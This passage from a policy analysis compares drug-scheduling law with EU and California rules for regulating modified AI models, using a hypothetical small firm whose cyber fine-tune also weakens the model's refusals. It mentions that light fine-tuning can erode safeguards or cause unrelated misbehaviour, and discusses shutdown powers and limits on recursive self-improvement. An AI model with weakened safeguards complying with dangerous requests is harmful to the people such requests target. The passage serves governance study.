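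The firm does not know that the new version also refuses fewer dangerous requests. This scenario is realistic. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards.

The firm used 1/40,000 of the original compute, so it is neither a new provider under the EU's one-third rule nor a frontier developer under California law. It currently has no duties under either set of rules.

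### Joining compute to capability

The Analogue Act is the obvious precedent for a two-part test, and the litigation over it showed that the choice between "and" and "or" to join the parts matters a great deal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 modified models, 20 exceed a compute trigger, 50 fail a capability test and 5 do both. A law that required both would cover 5 models, while one that required either would cover 65 (20 + 50 − 5).

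Hacker and Holweg propose that anyone who modifies a model should become a provider if either the modification uses more than a third of the original compute or "consequence scanning" reveals a major risk. Consequence scanning is a structured review, borrowed from engineering, of what could go wrong and how badly. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's well-kept machinery records would normally pass this review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They would also presume that a model distilled from a covered model has the same abilities unless there is evidence to the contrary.

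For most of SB 53's duties, California required developers to meet both a compute test and a revenue test, rather than pairing compute with capability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Amendments by a California State Assembly committee in July 2025 required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded them. Under that arrangement, compute determines who has duties and capability affects what they must do, which is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter.

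The weak point is the quality of the second test. Hacker and Holweg accept that measuring a change in risk properly takes statistical testing, which many modifiers could not afford. Consequence scanning is cheaper because it relies on an informed forecast, but a forecast can miss unexpected side effects. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to the new data.

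Large developers present a different problem, which is how to audit their release controls. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common minimum standard for cyber risk that depends on both a model's abilities and how it is released, such as how well the company checks its customers. Outsiders can already test those abilities in simulated attacks. But no official body can force companies to open their release controls to an audit against a shared standard, and SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework.

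A fixed compute trigger would also send more models for capability testing every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26. More efficient training may lower those totals, but the number of models sent for testing would still rise each year.

A test that required both parts would not cover the five-person firm. Under Hacker and Holweg's version, the firm's scan should flag the cyber risk, since the product's purpose is to find software flaws, but it could easily miss the weakened refusals. The firm would become a provider and would have to document its changes. If the added risk was systemic, the firm would also have to assess and reduce that risk.

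### Quick provisional designation

Temporary scheduling lets the DEA act on 30 days' notice, before it has a full scientific case. Under the regulation on FindLaw, a temporary order ends when the permanent rulemaking concludes, even if the order's time limit has not run out. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, courts cannot review these orders, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a defendant can challenge one in a criminal trial.

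The expiry date matters because listings without one tend to stay in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* notes that a drug usually remains in its schedule unless Congress or the DEA moves it. The briefing also describes how Congress guarded against delay in 2000, when it gave the Attorney General a deadline to schedule GHB and provided that the drug would count as scheduled even if the Attorney General missed the deadline.

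The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's compute threshold. American legislators have been reluctant to delegate that much authority. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, but the governor vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

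The federal government has instead acted without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal legislation. By August, ARI (2026) was describing the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

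The main danger of a fast procedure is that developers can't comply with criteria they have never seen, and officials could block a release for reasons that have little to do with safety. The DEA at least has to publish its grounds. An AI version should require the same, and its orders should expire. But it could not copy the DEA's 30-day wait for open-weight models, because a model that takes 19 minutes to download could be copied many times in a month. For these models, the procedure would have to apply before release or take effect at once, which would give developers less notice than drug sellers get.

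In the test case, an order naming the firm's model would require the firm to stop distributing it and perhaps to have it tested. The order would place no duties on the original developer. A second company could fine-tune the model slightly and release it under another name, so the order would also need to describe the class of models it covers, such as any version made from the firm's weights.

### Making the original developer plan for changes

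Drug law sometimes controls a substance because of what someone else could make from it. Under the U.S. Code (2024), officials scheduling a substance consider, among other factors, whether it is an "immediate precursor" of a controlled drug. The parallel with AI is limited, because a precursor's maker does not have to predict every drug a chemist might produce.

SB 1047 would have required that kind of foresight from AI developers by making them test for dangerous derivatives. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, according to a summary of the bill on Legiplex. Williams and colleagues support a similar duty for the original developer to work out which modifications could make the risk unacceptable and put safeguards in place where feasible. The developer might screen customers before letting them fine-tune a model, limit what they can change,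 or leave a margin in its safety assessment for later improvements. Several developers already claim to do some of this.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Many of these measures are impractical for open models, because the developer loses control of the weights. Even with a closed model, nobody can predict every modification. A developer worried about liability might forbid modification altogether or monitor customers closely, which would entrench large companies and threaten privacy. A company could also move risky fine-tuning to a subsidiary if the law restricted only the parent.

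In the test case, the original developer would have to try similar fine-tuning before release, since cybersecurity is a predictable use and $22,000 is a small budget. It might discover both the extra skill and the weaker refusals. If the results were bad enough, it could withhold the weights or warn users about such changes. The five-person firm would have no obligations, and after release the developer could do little about what the firm did. This repair seems best suited to cheap, predictable changes, which would also be the hardest for regulators to police one by one.

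### Light duties for modifiers

Drug law has a lighter option than prohibition for people with a legitimate use, such as the HALT Fentanyl Act's notification route for researchers. Williams and colleagues sketch something comparable for modifiers, based on three questions:

1. Does the law already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly changed its safeguards in a significant way?
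3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answers to the first question and at least one of the other two were yes. Reasons under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken steps to reduce it.

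The second question resembles the knowledge requirement in *McFadden*, and the third is closer to Britain's rule for suppliers who ought to have suspected that a product was psychoactive. As in drug law, these conditions protect people who make honest mistakes but also make cases harder to prove.

Williams and colleagues would not introduce such duties yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, then watch for harm from modified models. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Hacker and Holweg would go further now by creating a database of models and modifications, having the original developer and the modifier test models jointly, and simplifying compliance for small firms. They also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under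 the EU's revised product liability rules, and so might have to compensate people the model harms.

A common objection to regulating those who modify AI models is that they are too numerous and too small. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Narrow criteria would make registration more manageable. If one in 1,000 of the million models on Hugging Face needed registration and each took an official a day to review, five officials could review them all in about a year. Finding modifiers who did not register would be much harder. Careless and malicious firms would ignore the requirement while careful ones complied, much as a grey market in designer drugs survived despite a ban.

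The five-person firm would have to register, because it knew that its version was much better at a high-risk task. It would then need to show that the original safety assessment still held, or restrict who could use the model. If it had instead fine-tuned the model on recipes and accidentally weakened the refusals, it would have none of these duties, even if the result was more dangerous. The original developer could prevent this by warning that any fine-tuning may weaken safeguards. But that warning would give almost every modifier a reason to suspect a problem, so the third question would exclude almost no one.

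### Regulating the company

In the United States, anyone who lawfully manufactures, distributes or dispenses controlled drugs has to register with the DEA. The registration belongs to the business and covers all of its batches. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that AI statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

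The history of compute thresholds provides a good argument for a company-wide duty. Legislators designed the thresholds before developers began using long additional training to teach models to reason. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the thresholds would have missed the first of these reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. A company-wide duty would not depend on the compute behind each model, and it could cover the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and models still in internal testing.

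*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared before the legislature passed SB 53, explains that a test of company size can miss a small firm with a very capable model, such as DeepSeek, and include a large business that does little AI development. California combined the two approaches, and its legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during the debate. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear scope but concedes that the definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

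A newer version of the idea is a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules that bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was considering one for AI. Members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that the body's rules would be stifling. The scheme would still need a definition of "frontier developer".

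None of this would apply to the five-person firm. The original developer's general duties would include considering the risks of publishing its weights, but nobody would be responsible for the modified version. Company-based rules handle the subsidiary problem well if they count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. But they leave a wider gap for independent modifiers than any of the other fixes do.

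### The California and Carnegie recommendations

Two reports from November 2026 propose different next steps for California. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, mostly builds on SB 53. That law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which the government can then check. The Carnegie report recommends that California expand its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives detailed enough reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

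Under the report from California's Government Operations Agency, the state would rely less on companies' own rules. According to the Governor of California, there would be state baseline standards and independent testing, companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

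Two recently signed laws begin to provide for independent testing. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

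Read literally, the agency's plan would require the five-person firm to meet the baseline standards and pay for independent tests. If the tests cost $50,000 (an invented figure), that would be more than twice the cost of the fine-tuning. A legislature would probably exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, and would then need a criterion like the ones Williams and colleagues propose. The shutdown power would also be much weaker here than for a closed model, because the firm could stop offering its weights but could not switch off copies on other people's computers.

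Under the Carnegie approach, the firm has no safety framework for the government to verify unless the law requires it to write one. Better incident reporting might eventually reveal a problem with its model, but investigators would have to work out that the fine-tuning had caused it rather than the original model.
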